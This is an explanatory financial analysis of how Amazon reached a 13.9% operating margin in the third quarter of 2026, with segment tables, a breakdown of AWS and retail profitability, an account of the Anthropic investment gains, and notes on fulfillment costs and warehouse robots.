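# How Amazon reached a record 13.9% operating margin in the third quarter of 2026

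## What Amazon reported and what operating margin measures

Amazon.com, Inc. is an American company that runs online and physical stores, charges other merchants to sell through them, sells advertising and rents out computing power. On October 29, 2026, it published results for its third quarter, the three months ended September 30. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion on net sales of $201.9 billion, an operating margin of 13.9%, which it called its highest ever. The margin was 9.7% in the same quarter of 2025.

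Operating income is sales minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments. Operating margin is operating income divided by net sales, here $28.1 billion ÷ $201.9 billion = 13.9%. Of every $100 in sales, Amazon spent about $86 on running the business and kept about $14 as operating income. The margin rose 4.2 percentage points from 9.7% a year earlier, so Amazon earned about 44% more on each dollar of sales. Financial documents often give such changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

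Amazon (2025) reported $162.7 billion in costs for the third quarter of 2025: $88.7 billion for cost of sales, which is mainly merchandise and shipping, $27.7 billion for fulfillment, $29.0 billion for technology and infrastructure, $11.7 billion for sales and marketing, and $5.8 billion for administration and other items. A year later, total costs had risen 7% to about $173.8 billion, while sales had risen 12%.

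Sales grew by $21.8 billion and operating income grew by $10.7 billion, nearly half as much. Growth at Amazon's usual margins cannot explain this, because even its most profitable business has an operating margin below 40%. One reason is that costs were unusually high in the third quarter of 2025, when they included $4.3 billion of special charges for a legal settlement and severance pay. Amazon may also have become cheaper to run.

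Two accounting rules also affect the ratio. The first determines how much of an item's price counts toward net sales, the denominator. When Amazon sells a $50 lamp from its own stock, it records the full $50, but when an independent merchant sells the same lamp through Amazon's store, Amazon records only its commission and any fees for storage and delivery. In its release for the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that such merchants accounted for 61% of units sold, so net sales exclude part of the price of many items sold through its stores.

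The other rule concerns long-lived assets such as data centers, servers and warehouses. Cash spent on them is capital expenditure, which does not immediately reduce operating income. Amazon records the purchase as an asset, then charges part of its cost, called depreciation, against operating income in each year of the asset's useful life. Amazon could therefore report a record margin even though its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure, net of sale proceeds and incentives) was negative over the twelve months to September 2026.

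### The three segments

Amazon reports sales and operating income for three segments. North America and International, together the retail segments, include Amazon's stores, services to merchants, Prime memberships and other subscriptions, and advertising. Amazon divides sales between these two segments by store rather than by the buyer's address. *Segment Information*, a note in Amazon's annual report, defines International to include exports from the internationally focused online stores, even to customers in the United States, and to exclude exports from the North American ones. The third segment, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells computing, storage, database, AI and other services to start-ups, large companies, government agencies and universities around the world.

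| | Sales, Q3 2025 ($bn) | Operating income, Q3 2025 ($bn) | Margin, Q3 2025 | Sales, Q3 2026 ($bn) | Operating income, Q3 2026 ($bn) | Margin, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 106.3 | 4.8 | 4.5% | 112.9 | 8.7 | 7.7% |
| International | 40.9 | 1.2 | 2.9% | 43.1 | 1.6 | 3.7% |
| AWS | 33.0 | 11.4 | 34.6% | 46.0 | 17.8 | 38.6% |
| Whole company | 180.2 | 17.4 | 9.7% | 201.9 | 28.1 | 13.9% |

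The 2026 segment margins are calculated from rounded dollar figures, so the last digit may be slightly off. The effect is largest for International, where operating income of $1.6 billion could be anywhere from $1.55 billion to $1.65 billion, giving a margin between 3.6% and 3.8%. For AWS, Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives more precise figures of $17.77 billion in operating income on $45.98 billion in sales, a margin of 38.65%. This is on the boundary between rounding to 38.6% and 38.7%, and 东方财富网's *亚马逊财报会* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives 38.7%.

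Amazon's segments have very different operating margins. AWS brought in 23% of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2026 and 63% of its operating income. AWS contributed 8.8 percentage points of the 13.9% margin, North America 4.3 and International 0.8. Each contribution is the segment's operating income divided by the whole company's sales.

Amazon reports operating income for each segment but not for the lines of business within its retail segments, North America and International. For those lines it publishes only sales, divided into online stores, physical stores, seller services, advertising, subscriptions and a small remainder. In the third quarter of 2025 the six lines added up exactly to the retail segments' $147.2 billion of sales. Advertising sales were $17.7 billion, but the profit on them is included in the two segments' operating income, so readers have to estimate how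 much advertising contributes to the margin.

### How narrow the record was

Amazon's operating margin had been rising for a year when it reached 13.9%. The table shows operating margin and net income from the start of 2025.

| Quarter | Sales ($bn) | Operating income ($bn) | Operating margin | Net income ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 155.7 | 18.4 | 11.8% | 17.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 167.7 | 19.2 | 11.4% | 18.2 |
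| Q3 2025 | 180.2 | 17.4 | 9.7% | 21.2 |
| Q4 2025 | 213.4 | 25.0 | 11.7% | 21.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 181.5 | 23.9 | 13.1% | 30.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 200.6 | 27.5 | 13.7% | 62.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 201.9 | 28.1 | 13.9% | 20.7 |

The previous record, 13.7%, was set one quarter earlier. Before rounding, the new record is 0.20 to 0.25 percentage points higher, which is $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion of operating income at this level of sales. The gain over the third quarter of 2025 is much larger, at 4.2 points, partly because that quarter had the lowest margin in the series. Margins calculated over four quarters depend less on the choice of starting point. Amazon's operating margin was about 13.1% in the twelve months to September 2026, up from 11.0% in the twelve months before.

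Every segment's margin fell between the second and third quarters of 2026. North America went from 7.9% to 7.7%, International from 4.1% to 3.7% and AWS from 39.4% to 38.6%. The company's margin still rose because it is an average of the three segment margins, weighted by each segment's share of sales, and AWS, the segment with the highest margin, went from 21% of sales to 23%. AWS sales grew 9% over the same period, while retail sales fell about 1.5%, as Amazon had held Prime Day, its summer sale, in the second quarter in most large countries.

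Analysts separate changes in a company's margin into a mix effect, which comes from a higher-margin segment growing as a share of sales, and a rate effect, which comes from changes in the segments' own margins. If every segment had kept its second-quarter margin, the shift toward AWS would have raised Amazon's margin by about half a percentage point, but lower segment margins offset about 0.3 of a point of that gain. The increase from the previous record was therefore entirely a mix effect. Compared with the third quarter of 2025, both effects raised the company's margin, since all three segments also increased their own margins.

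The result was better than Amazon had forecast. In July, Amazon projected third-quarter operating income of $22.5 billion to $26.5 billion on sales of $197 billion to $202 billion. The highest income divided by the lowest sales gives a margin of 13.5%, so no result within the forecast would have set a record. It is hard to judge how surprising the quarter was, because Amazon's forecasts have recently been cautious. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) had projected operating income of at most $24 billion and then earned $27.5 billion. The forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 was closer, with Amazon expecting $21 billion to $26 billion and earning $25 billion.

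### Why net income fell

Operating income rose 61% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, but net income, the profit left after interest, tax and investment results, fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion. Net income fell mainly because the 2025 quarter had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Amazon's investments in Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. Operating income excludes such gains, so they raised net income in that quarter without affecting the operating margin.

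In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon had operating income of $17.4 billion and non-operating income of $10.7 billion, most of it the Anthropic gain, which brought pre-tax income to $28.2 billion. After $6.9 billion of tax and a $0.1 billion loss on other holdings, net income was $21.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, operating income alone was almost the same as the previous year's pre-tax income, which is why net income barely changed.

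If the gain was taxed at the quarter's average rate of about 24.5%, it added roughly $7.2 billion to net income in 2025. Without it, net income would have been about $14 billion, and the 2026 figure would have been an increase of nearly half.

Gains from Anthropic have made net income an unreliable measure of Amazon's business. Amazon recorded another $16.8 billion of these gains in the first quarter of 2026, and in the second quarter it had $53.4 billion of other non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. Net income was 31% of sales that quarter. In the third quarter, net income fell by two thirds while operating income rose. The gains also bring in little cash when Amazon books them, so Amazon subtracts non-operating income from net income when it calculates cash from operations.

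One-off items also affect operating income. The special charges of 2025 count as operating costs, so they reduced operating income in the third quarter of that year. The same quarter included an unusual gain that raised net income but not operating income. Comparisons with that quarter therefore make growth in operating income look larger, and growth in net income look smaller, than the ordinary business would warrant.

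The 13.9% operating margin excludes the rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, but it includes any profit Amazon earns from Anthropic as an AWS customer, because Anthropic's payments for computing count as AWS sales. Anthropic is a large customer. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, the AI chips that Amazon designs.

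### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for the increase from 9.7% to 13.9%. The first is that AWS grew much faster than the rest of Amazon and raised its already high margin. The second is that the stores and the advertising in them increased their combined operating income by more than $4 billion. The third is cost-cutting, especially the elimination of jobs that Amazon planned in 2025. The fourth is that much of the increase comes from an easy comparison and the calendar. On this view, 2026 should be compared with an adjusted base, meaning the third quarter of 2025 without its special charges. These explanations overlap. For instance, the severance pay that lowered operating income in 2025 was for job cuts that may have raised it in 2026.

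## The argument that AWS produced the record

AWS grew much faster than the rest of Amazon. From the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, its sales rose 39.3% to $46.0 billion and its operating income rose 55% to $17.8 billion. AWS brought in less than a quarter of Amazon's sales but accounted for $6.3 billion, or 59%, of the company's $10.7 billion increase in operating income.

In the third quarter of 2026, AWS earned nearly 39 cents of operating income per dollar of sales, while the retail segments together earned less than 7. AWS also grew from 18% of Amazon's sales to 23% in a year, and this shift toward the higher-margin business raised the company's overall margin.

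AWS looks even more important when the special charges in the third quarter of 2025 are excluded. Without them, operating income that quarter would have been $21.7 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so the increase to $28.1 billion a year later was $6.4 billion. AWS produced between 71% and 99% of that increase, depending on how much of the 2025 severance pay it bore. If it bore none, the retail segments earned about $10.3 billion in both quarters, excluding the charges. The comparison puts the retail segments at a disadvantage because Prime Day fell in the third quarter in 2025 but mostly in the second quarter in 2026.

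AWS's annual growth rate has risen for six quarters in a row. It was 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025, the fastest pace since 2022 according to investingLive's *Amazon tops Q3 estimates, sees strong Q4 holiday sales* (2025). It then rose to 24%, 28%, 36.7% and 39.3%. D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October to expect growth of 40% in each of the next two years.

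AWS's quarter-to-quarter growth slowed, though. AWS added $4.6 billion of sales between the first and second quarters of 2026 and $3.8 billion between the second and third. According to 东方财富网's account of the October call, management said that the amount of new capacity naturally varies from quarter to quarter and that much more was coming.

Jassy attributes the growth to AI and ordinary cloud computing bringing in business for each other. On the call, which Millward (2026) covered in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, he said that customers place their applications and data in AWS's cloud. They then run AI models (inference) close to that data and buy more computing, storage and networking for the software around the models. On this account, AI also accounts for some of the growth in ordinary computing.

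### Whether AWS's share of profit is rising

AWS's share of Amazon's operating income fell between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, contrary to the common claim that it is growing. The financial news site Barchart put AWS's operating income in the 2025 quarter at $11.43 billion, or 65.6% of the company's $17.42 billion. A year later, AWS earned $17.77 billion of $28.1 billion, or about 63.2%.

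AWS's share of operating income was high in 2025 because the special charges had reduced Amazon's total. The $2.5 billion legal settlement was charged to the North America segment, so it lowered Amazon's operating income but not AWS's. Adding the settlement back reduces AWS's share from 65.6% to 57.4%.

Amazon did not say how much of the $1.8 billion of severance each segment bore. If AWS bore none of it, adding it back raises only the company's total, and AWS's share falls further, to 52.6%. If AWS bore all of it, AWS's operating income rises to $13.2 billion and its share is 60.9%. The true share is below 60.9%, because VectorShift, a site that summarizes earnings calls, reports that the International segment also bore some of the severance. The whole range is below 63.2%, so AWS's share rose from the adjusted base however the severance was divided.

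The share also rose during 2026. By the figures in Belcourt's *AMZN* (2026), AWS earned $14.16 billion in the first quarter, or 59% of Amazon's operating income. Its share was 60% in the second quarter and 63% in the third. Part of the third-quarter increase came from the retail segments, which earned about half a billion dollars less than in the second quarter, when Prime Day and tariff refunds had helped them. The share also varies with the season, and was only about 50% in the fourth quarter of 2025, when holiday shopping lifted retail earnings.

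In any case, a rising share would be weak evidence that AWS produced the record. If AWS and the stores both became more profitable but the stores improved faster, AWS's share would fall even though AWS was raising the company's margin.

### AWS's margin since early 2025

AWS's own margin rose four percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026 but did not reach a new high. The figures for the first half of 2025 are calculated from the year-on-year changes that Amazon reported in 2026.

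| Quarter | AWS sales ($bn) | AWS operating income ($bn) | AWS margin | Share of Amazon's operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 29.3 | 11.5 | 39.5% | 63% |
| Q2 2025 | 30.9 | 10.2 | 32.9% | 53% |
| Q3 2025 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 34.6% | 66% |
| Q4 2025 | 35.6 | 12.5 | 35.0% | 50% |
| Q1 2026 | 37.6 | 14.2 | 37.7% | 59% |
| Q2 2026 | 42.2 | 16.6 | 39.4% | 60% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.0 | 17.8 | 38.6% | 63% |

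AWS's margin fell by more than six points in the second quarter of 2025 and took a year to recover. The latest figure is high, but AWS has had similar margins before. Fortune (2024) reported an AWS margin of 38% for the third quarter of 2024, up from 30% a year earlier. AWS's margin was also slightly higher than the latest figure in the first quarter of 2025, when Amazon's overall margin was only 11.8%.

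Over the six quarters leading to the 13.9% record, AWS grew from 19% to 23% of Amazon's sales, and the combined margin of the retail segments rose from about 5.4% to 6.6%. AWS's own margin fell slightly over that period, so it contributed to the record mainly by becoming a larger part of Amazon.

Part of the drop in the second quarter of 2025 was seasonal, because Amazon's annual pay cycle raises the cost of employee share awards at that time of year. Dolphin Research's *AMZN (Trans)* (2026) lists the same increase among the costs that Amazon included in its forecast for the second quarter of 2026. AWS's margin still rose that quarter, so other savings or higher sales must have more than covered the increase.

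The third quarter of 2025 is a poor baseline for AWS, as it is for the whole company, because it included $1.8 billion in severance. If AWS bore a third of that, or $0.6 billion, its margin without the cost would have been about 36.5%, and the increase over the year would have been roughly two percentage points instead of four. The increase would disappear if AWS bore $1.3 billion. That seems unlikely, since other segments also paid severance, but Amazon has not published a figure that rules it out.

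Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, has repeatedly warned against treating any one quarter's margin as permanent. On the call for the third quarter of 2025, according to VectorShift, management said that AWS's margins would keep fluctuating because of depreciation on AI equipment. In July 2026, a JPMorgan analyst asked what had driven AWS's 39% margin and whether AWS could sustain it. According to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, an English transcript with a Chinese translation, Olsavsky replied that the margin had risen 6.5 points in a year, or 5.2 points without an accounting gain on energy contracts.

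Olsavsky added that AWS's margin depends on how much Amazon is investing and on the balance between AI and other services. But he said AWS's profitability "isn't random" and credited efficiency gains, better use of capacity and close control of fixed costs. The margin fell to 38.6% in the third quarter. Without the energy gain, the second-quarter margin would have been about 38.1%, so the ordinary business may have improved slightly even as the reported margin fell.

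### How AWS came to keep more of each dollar

AWS's margin rose over the year because its costs grew more slowly than its sales. Costs rose 31%, from $21.6 billion to $28.2 billion. Sales rose by $13.0 billion, and AWS kept 49% of that increase as operating income, compared with 34.6% of all its sales a year earlier. If the 2025 costs included severance, the gap between cost growth and sales growth looks wider than it was. Amazon's executives give several other reasons for the gap but have not said how much any of them contributed.

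The simplest explanation is that AWS has little idle equipment. A server costs money from the day AWS puts it into service, whether or not anyone rents it. Suppose a group of servers costs $60 a month to own and run and brings in $100 when customers rent all of them, for a margin of 40%. If customers rent only 80% of them, sales fall to $80, costs stay close to $60, and the margin drops to about 25%.

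Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds in October and that "customers are gobbling it up". *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that he said in July that Amazon would be short of capacity for the rest of 2026 and that he expected the same in 2027. AWS buys servers only a few months before it puts them into service, when it can already see much of the demand for them, but it has to start spending on a data center about two years before the servers go in.

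Once customers are renting nearly all of AWS's capacity, filling idle machines cannot raise the margin much more, and further improvement has to come from higher prices or lower costs.

AWS also spreads some of its costs over more sales. For example, it does not need twice as many engineers to maintain its storage software when customers store twice as much data. Olsavsky said in July that software and process improvements were helping AWS get more use out of its servers, which reduces the number it has to buy for a given amount of work. Amazon's job cuts may also have held down AWS's costs, but the company does not report the savings by segment.

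### Amazon's own chips

Besides its Trainium AI chips, Amazon designs general-purpose processors called Graviton. The price of a finished chip from a supplier such as Nvidia includes the supplier's profit. If AWS uses an Amazon-designed chip instead, Amazon pays for development and manufacturing but can keep that margin or pass some of it on to customers through lower prices.

Use of these chips is growing quickly. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* put the chip business's annual run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Jassy gave a figure of more than $25 billion in July. By that month, 98% of the thousand largest customers of EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, were using Graviton. Jassy said Graviton offers up to 30% to 40% more performance for the price than other processors.

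AWS does not keep all the savings from Amazon's chips. According to 东方财富网, management estimated that customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter by using them. The chips can still raise AWS's profit if lower prices attract more business or if AWS keeps part of the savings. How AWS and its customers divide the savings is unknown, so it is impossible to say how much of the margin increase came from the chips.

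Demand for Trainium is strong enough that Amazon plans to start selling the chips to other companies for their own data centers at the end of 2027. It will have to weigh those sales against its own needs, because the supply of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, is limited. Management pointed out that Amazon gets paid only once for a chip it sells, but can rent out a chip in an AWS data center for years.

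AWS's margin also benefits from having most of its capacity in data centers that Amazon owns or leases for long periods. Some competitors rent capacity from "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in hosting AI chips. Jassy estimated that doing so lowers operating margin by about 35 percentage points, Millward reported. At AWS's current margin, a reduction of that size would leave less than 4 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue. The estimate is Jassy's own, and it mostly concerns arrangements made by Amazon's rivals. Owning or leasing data centers also does more to explain why AWS's margin is high than why it rose, since AWS was already running its own data centers in 2025.

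### Prices for older equipment

Some of Amazon's older chips have recently held or gained value, although chips usually lose value as newer ones appear. Short-term capacity on earlier versions of Trainium now sells for more than it did in the first half of 2026, according to 东方财富网. The backlog of orders for the previous generation of Graviton also doubled in a quarter, even though Graviton5 was already available.

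When AWS raises the price of equipment that Amazon already owns, most of the increase becomes operating income, because the cost of running the equipment hardly depends on what the customer pays. But such increases probably affect a small part of AWS's sales. Jassy said in July that customers were reserving most AI capacity under contracts of at least five years, and the price in those contracts is fixed for the full term. AWS can therefore profit quickly from a shortage only on capacity that it rents out for short periods.

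### Core and AI profit

Management divides AWS into AI services and "core", which is everything else, including ordinary computing, storage and databases. In October, management said core computing and storage were growing at their fastest rate in years. Amazon doesn't publish operating income or margin for either part, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much of AWS's profit comes from AI.

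The few figures it gives suggest that the core business is still much larger than AI. In July, Jassy put AI sales at more than $25 billion a year, out of $169 billion for AWS. That is about 15%, or somewhat more if AI sales were well above $25 billion. He also said AI sales had at least doubled in a year.

Those statements allow a rough estimate of how fast core was growing. AWS's annualized sales rose by about $45 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If AI sales were $25 billion and had been no more than half that a year earlier, AI supplied between $12.5 billion and $25 billion of the increase. Core supplied the rest, which implies that it grew by between 17% and 30%. A higher figure for AI would change the range, but core cannot have grown much faster than 30%.

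AI helps core grow because much of the work around an AI model runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. Ordinary processors do most of the work when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, searches a database or runs other software. They also handle much of the training that developers give a model after its initial training. Core also grows because companies are still moving older systems into the cloud. Jassy estimates that about 85% of global spending on information technology still goes to equipment on customers' own premises.

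Core also has the higher margin. In October 2024, an analyst asked Jassy what would happen to AWS's profits as AI became a larger part of the business, Fortune reported. He acknowledged that Amazon has to spend heavily on data centers and chips before it can sell their capacity. Two years later, management said that AI margins were still below core margins and that component prices were adding to the pressure, according to 东方财富网.

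Jassy prefers to compare AI margins with core margins at the same age. In July he said that AI margins were following the same path as core margins had and were "a little bit ahead". By October he was saying that they were rising fast and were "well ahead" of core margins at a comparable stage, as Millward reported. Outsiders cannot check this because the early core margins are not public. AWS began selling cloud services in 2006, but Amazon did not report it as a separate segment until 2015. Even if AI margins are ahead of early core margins, they could still be very low.

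AWS's overall margin is compatible with very different margins for AI and the core business. If AI was 15% of AWS's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and had a margin of 30%, the core business must have had a margin of about 41% to produce the reported 39.4%. If AI made no profit, the core business must have earned about 46%. In either case, the core business would have produced at least 88% of AWS's operating income.

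As AI grows, the mix of AI and core sales matters more to AWS's margin. Suppose AI earns a 10% margin and core earns 44.5%. If AI went from 15% of AWS's sales to 25% and neither margin changed, AWS's margin would fall by about 3.5 points. AI sales have been growing faster than core sales, so this effect was probably holding AWS's margin down over the past year. The margin rose anyway, so higher margins in AI, core or both more than offset the effect.

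An AI business with a 20% margin would lower AWS's average margin but raise Amazon's, because 20% is well above what Amazon earns on the rest of its sales. AI could therefore have helped produce the record even if it was less profitable than the rest of AWS. With a margin below about 14%, it would have lowered Amazon's margin too, leaving aside any core business it brought in.

### The order backlog

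AWS's growth rests on a large backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but AWS has not yet delivered. At the end of September 2026 the backlog was $578 billion, or about three years of sales at the current rate. It was $244 billion at the end of 2025, after growing 22% in three months, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. By the middle of 2026 it had reached $496 billion.

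Amazon counts orders in the backlog as sales only when it provides the service, so they did not add to the third quarter's operating income. They do make new servers less likely to stand idle. Jassy said in July that customers had already reserved most of the capacity Amazon planned to add in 2027 and quite a lot of what it planned for 2028. In October he said Amazon could see its largest deals into 2029.

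Management describes the backlog as diversified, and the agreements Amazon announced in October included ones with Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Salesforce, Verizon and NATO. But Amazon does not publish how much each customer has ordered, and AI developers clearly account for a large part. MarketBeat reported that, in the first quarter of 2026, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium capacity. If all of that was in the backlog, it made up about 45% of the July total. Jassy said that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had made multi-year Trainium commitments measured in gigawatts of power.

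In July, Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell. At one end are AI developers, which use enormous amounts of computing, and at the other are companies using AI to save money on tasks such as customer service. In the middle are the programs that businesses run every day, most of which make little use of AI so far. Jassy expects this middle group to become the largest source of demand, but does not know whether it will grow as fast as demand from the AI developers has.

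The contracts also fix prices. Jassy said in July that AWS takes current costs into account when it signs a new agreement, but that the price then holds for the length of the contract. Memory prices had already risen by then, and Jassy gave them as the reason for adding about $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026. If AWS agreed on a price before memory costs rose and still has to buy the servers, it will earn less on that contract than planned unless it saves money elsewhere.

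## The argument that the stores and advertising did more than they are credited with

The retail segments' operating income rose 72%, from $6.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $10.3 billion a year later, while AWS's rose 55%. Retail sales grew only about 6%, from $147.2 billion to $156.0 billion, so the retail margin rose from 4.1% to 6.6%. The two retail segments accounted for $4.3 billion, or 40%, of Amazon's $10.7 billion increase in operating income.

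Jassy thinks investors overlook the stores' progress. He told analysts that "some folks are sleeping a bit" on it (James, 2026, *Amazon CEO says retail business is being slept on*). In the earnings release, he said that wider selection and faster delivery were increasing Amazon's share of the retail market, with improving margins.

Much of the $4.3 billion increase, however, comes from a low starting point, because the $2.5 billion legal settlement reduced the 2025 figure. Without the settlement, retail operating income would have grown from $8.5 billion to $10.3 billion, or 21%. Excluding the retail segments' share of that quarter's severance, which is unknown, would reduce the growth further, possibly to zero.

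### Retail margins over several quarters

A longer series gives a better idea of how much the stores improved. Advertising is included in the retail figures and also shown separately.

| Quarter | Retail sales ($bn) | Retail operating income ($bn) | Retail margin | Advertising sales ($bn) | Advertising as a share of retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 136.8 | 9.0 | 6.6% | 15.7 | 11.5% |
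| Q3 2025 | 147.2 | 6.0 | 4.1% | 17.7 | 12.0% |
| Q4 2025 | 177.8 | 12.5 | 7.0% | 21.3 | 12.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 143.9 | 9.7 | 6.7% | 17.2 | 12.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 158.4 | 10.9 | 6.9% | 19.8 | 12.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 156.0 | 10.3 | 6.6% | 19.6 | 12.6% |

The retail margin in the record quarter was lower than in any of the previous three quarters, and about the same as in the second quarter of 2025. The stores therefore help explain the rise over the year but not the new record.

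The improvement is clearer over twelve months. The retail segments earned about 6.8% of sales in the year to September 2026, up from about 5.7% the year before. Special charges reduced both margins. Amazon (2026) reported $2.4 billion in such charges for the fourth quarter of 2025: $1.1 billion for Italian tax disputes and a lawsuit, $730 million for severance, and $610 million for write-downs, mostly on physical stores. Without any special charges in either year, the retail margin rose from about 6.5% to about 7.2%, a gain of 0.7 percentage points, some of which came from tariff refunds in the second quarter of 2026.

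North America's margin has been rising for at least two years. MBI Deep Dives' *Amazon 3Q'25 Update* (2025) calculated that the segment's margin in the third quarter of 2025 would have been 6.9% without the settlement, about one point more than a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 7.7%. The underlying gain over the last year was probably less than 0.8 points, because North America's share of the severance lowered the 6.9% figure.

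International's margin rose from 2.9% to 3.7%, which added about $0.4 billion of operating income. Its sales grew 5%, or 8% excluding changes in exchange rates. The segment is still much less profitable than North America. It brought in 28% of retail sales in the third quarter of 2026 but only about 16% of retail operating income.

### A shift from goods to services

Amazon's sales of its own goods grew slowly. James reported that sales in online stores rose 2% to $68.5 billion and sales in physical stores rose 2% to $5.7 billion. Together, they added a little over $1 billion to sales in a quarter that no longer included most of Prime Day.

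Most of the $8.8 billion increase in retail sales came from services. Advertising added $1.9 billion. Other services, mainly seller services and subscriptions, grew by about 10% and added roughly $5.5 billion. Amazon's own goods therefore fell from about 49% of retail sales to just under 48%.

This shift toward services tends to raise the retail margin because Amazon does not have to buy merchandise to earn commissions, subscription fees or advertising revenue. But part of the revenue from seller fees covers the cost of storing and delivering merchants' goods, and Prime subscriptions help pay for fast delivery and video. How much the shift adds to the margin depends on the profit in each line of business, which Amazon does not disclose.

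### How Amazon lowers the cost of an order

Workers or machines shelve arriving stock, pick the items a customer has ordered online, pack them and sort the parcels by destination. A truck takes each parcel to a local delivery station, and a van takes it to the customer's door. Amazon can reduce the cost of an order by shortening the journey, combining items or using less labor at each stage.

How far a parcel travels depends on where Amazon stores its stock. If the nearest warehouse with a customer's toothpaste is 1,500 miles away, the parcel needs a long truck journey or a flight and passes through several sorting centers. Keeping popular items in many regions removes most of that distance and some of the handling. It also makes delivery faster, so Amazon does not always have to choose between speed and cost. But Amazon has to forecast demand for each region, and stock in the wrong place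 either sits unsold or makes the long journey anyway.

Good placement also lets Amazon put more items in each box. Suppose picking an item costs $1, and packing and delivering a box costs $4. Two items sent separately cost $10, or $5 each, while the same two in one box cost $6, or $3 each. Amazon can combine them only if both are in the same building when the customer orders, or if it moves one of them first.

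Each delivery costs less when a van's stops are closer together. If a van and driver cost $360 a day and deliver 180 parcels, each delivery costs $2.00. With 200 parcels on the same route, the cost falls to $1.80. Amazon therefore gains from customers who order often, even when each order is small.

Groceries and household basics matter here because people buy them often. Management said sales of these goods were growing three times as fast as sales in other retail categories, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Customers who bought fresh food with same-day delivery also bought seven times as many everyday essentials as customers who did not use the service, and spent more than twice as much on other goods such as clothing and furnishings. Households that already buy a lot from Amazon have more reason to try same-day groceries, which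 probably explains some of the difference.

### Warehouse robots

Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses. In his letter to shareholders, Jassy traced the program to the 2012 purchase of Kiva, a robotics company. The robots help stow, pick and sort goods and move them around the building. Jassy expects them to speed up delivery, make it cheaper to stock a wider selection and take over movements that strain and injure workers.

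Management said on the October call that Amazon had doubled its fleet of robotic arms during 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported. The arms include Sparrow, which picks up individual products, and Cardinal, which handles packed parcels. Their work is harder to automate than moving shelves because they have to recognize and grip objects of many shapes.

A robot lowers operating costs only if it saves more in wages and other expenses than it adds in depreciation, maintenance and electricity. Robots help most in busy buildings, because Amazon can reduce workers' hours in slow weeks but a robot's depreciation continues. Amazon does not publish its savings from robots, so their effect on the third quarter's margin is unknown.

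Robots may have a much larger effect later. EMARKETER's *Amazon’s Q3 results highlight AI’s growing influence across the organization* cited a *New York Times* report that Amazon planned to use robots in place of more than 500,000 warehouse jobs. Amazon would keep its headcount flat while doubling the number of products it sells by 2033. That would halve the number of workers per item sold, or cut it by about 8% a year if the reduction started in 2025.

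Amazon's holiday hiring suggests that it still needs many more people when volume rises. *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that the company planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States, up 20% from 250,000 in 2025. By comparison, Amazon forecast fourth-quarter sales growth of 12% to 16%, according to Xinhua. The comparison is rough because seasonal workers are only part of the workforce, and Amazon may be using more of them in place of permanent staff.

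### Whether the cost per unit is falling

Brian Olsavsky credited robotics with helping Amazon reduce its fulfillment cost per unit for a fourth consecutive year, even though fuel and transport had become more expensive, according to 华尔街见闻. Readers can check whether the cost per unit fell by comparing how fast Amazon's fulfillment and shipping costs grew with how fast its unit sales grew. For example, if costs rise 12% and units rise 15%, the cost per unit falls by about 2.6% (1.12 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.974).

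In MBI Deep Dives' figures, which go back to 2015, fulfillment and shipping costs almost always grew faster than paid units until the third quarter of 2022. That timing fits management's account, since four years of improvement ending in 2026 would have begun in 2023.

Even a correct result would not prove that warehouses had become more efficient, because the average item is changing. A tube of toothpaste costs less to handle than a television, and four groceries in one bag cost less per item to deliver than four separate parcels. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported 15% growth in store units, while sales excluding currency effects grew 12% in North America and 11% in International, so the average unit brought in less money. If Amazon spends 3% less to deliver each item but also receives 3% less for it, its margin does not improve.

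Fulfillment and shipping costs as a share of retail sales would be a better guide to the margin. But Amazon counts only its fees as revenue when a merchant sells an item, so a shift toward merchant sales can raise this ratio even when nothing has changed in the warehouse. It is best to use both measures.

Segment results allow a rougher check on the latest quarter. The retail segments' total costs, including merchandise, rose 5.0% to $145.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $138.7 billion a year earlier excluding the settlement. Their sales rose 6.0%. If the retail segments bore all the severance in the year-earlier quarter, excluding that too raises the cost increase to 6.4%, slightly more than the growth in sales. Either any savings on delivery were small enough for other costs to offset most of them, or Amazon passed them on to customers through lower prices and faster service.

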